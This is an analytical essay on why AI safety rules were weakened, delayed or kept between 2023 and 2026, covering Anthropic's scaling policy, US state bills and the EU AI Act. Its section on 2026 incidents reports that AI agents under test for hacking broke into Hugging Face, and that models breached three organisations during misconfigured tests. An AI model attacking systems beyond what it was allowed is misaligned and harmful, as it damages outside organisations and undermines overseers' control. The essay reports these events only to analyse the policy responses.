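From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that the company would pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. A new version dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports instead.

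No government had imposed Anthropic's pledge, and no angry public wanted it gone. Anthropic bore the burden of keeping it and could change the policy whenever it liked. Safety measures can therefore weaken without any overreach, because keeping them puts a company at a disadvantage while competitors carry on. Blaming overreach for a law's fate requires showing that the law fared worse than it would have under competition alone.

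California's bill lost its shutdown duty, New York's lost its ban on unsafe releases, and Anthropic's pledge lost its promise to pause. All three ended up relying mainly on disclosure. That might mean that companies and governors object to any rule that can stop a model. The EU is an exception, because the AI Act lets the Commission have a dangerous general-purpose model withdrawn, and the companies' request to pause the Act didn't remove that power.

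### Five explanations for what happened to nine rules

A change of federal government ended Biden's order requiring reports from developers, but it can't explain much of what happened in the states. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53. In Colorado, Polis signed both laws, and the same state senator, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored them. The new federal administration did matter in Utah, because it wrote the letter.

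The White House cites competition with China as a reason to limit state laws, but the governors' decisions show little sign of that concern. In his veto message, Newsom raised concerns about innovation but did not mention China. New York's revenue test may exempt Chinese developers, which a state worried about Chinese competition would be unlikely to do. Commercial competition explains Anthropic's decision better than rivalry with China explains any of the state laws.

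Industry money is a better explanation, but mostly for why bills were narrowed. Developers won weaker terms in California and New York, but they got no moratorium, and CCIA failed to stop Connecticut's law. The Springfield Business Journal reports that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, blamed Washington's failure to act on politicians "captive to special interests". Blocking a federal law is also easier than getting one passed. The lack of technical standards explains the European delay well but has no obvious connection to the American vetoes and rewrites.

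The remaining factor is overreach, and broad rules were set back at a higher rate than narrow ones. Of the three broad rules (Colorado's original act, Connecticut's law and the EU's high-risk duties), two were delayed or replaced. Of the six narrow rules, three (SB 1047, RAISE and the Utah bill) were lost or narrowed.

A gap that small means very little with nine cases. If chance alone decided which five rules suffered, at least two of the three broad rules would be among them about 60% of the time (in 50 of the 84 ways to pick three rules from nine). If Connecticut also cut back its law, six rules would have suffered, including all three broad ones, and chance would still produce that result 24% of the time.

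The result also depends on how one classifies the cases. SB 53 counts here as kept, but developers had won changes before it passed. Counting it as narrowed would raise the rate for narrow rules to four in six, the same as for broad rules.

The main problem is that nobody assigned scope at random, and more cases wouldn't solve it. SB 53 was modest partly because Newsom had vetoed its stronger predecessor. Hochul offered California's text because California had already passed it. Legislators who expect resistance write narrow rules, and they do so where the industry is strongest. A narrow rule may therefore survive because legislators had already conceded the points opponents would have fought. The California, New York and Illinois laws also copy one another, so they are not really three separate tests.

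The nine cases still rule out some strong claims. Utah shows that modest scope doesn't guarantee survival, and Connecticut passed a broad law over industry opposition. But the cases can't be used to estimate the yearly chances of repeal in the earlier comparison of a broad and a narrow rule, especially as several of the laws haven't taken effect yet.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Until then, most arguments for safety laws had been about harms that hadn't happened.

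OpenAI's position changed the most. It had opposed SB 1047, and in June 2026 it said government vetting of its customers should not become the default. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports. Later that month it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, although no law required it to. By mid-September Altman, Amodei and Musk were all asking for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

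The incidents plausibly caused OpenAI's change, but the company also had a reputation to repair after its own agents attacked someone. National rules could also have suited OpenAI, because the FRONTIER Act, as it then stood, would have stopped states from adding their own duties. The July attack can't explain Amodei's change, because he had already asked for binding rules in June, citing what Anthropic's own model could do.

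Politicians in Washington responded less. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, but President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". By early December, the attack on Hugging Face had not led to a federal statute.

It may have contributed to the White House accord of 29 September, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI risk. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. This was a real change for the administration, which had dismissed new limits two weeks earlier. But Illinois had made outside audits compulsory before the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents can't explain the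 strictest state law.

Support in Congress for AI safety rules looked stronger after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus that will help investigate failures of AI systems. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

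The timing suggests that the elections mattered more than the incidents. Trahan published her outline four months after the attack on Hugging Face but only 16 days after Democrats won both chambers. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes. Many Republican votes for a bill like hers in 2027 would be better evidence that the incidents changed legislators' minds.
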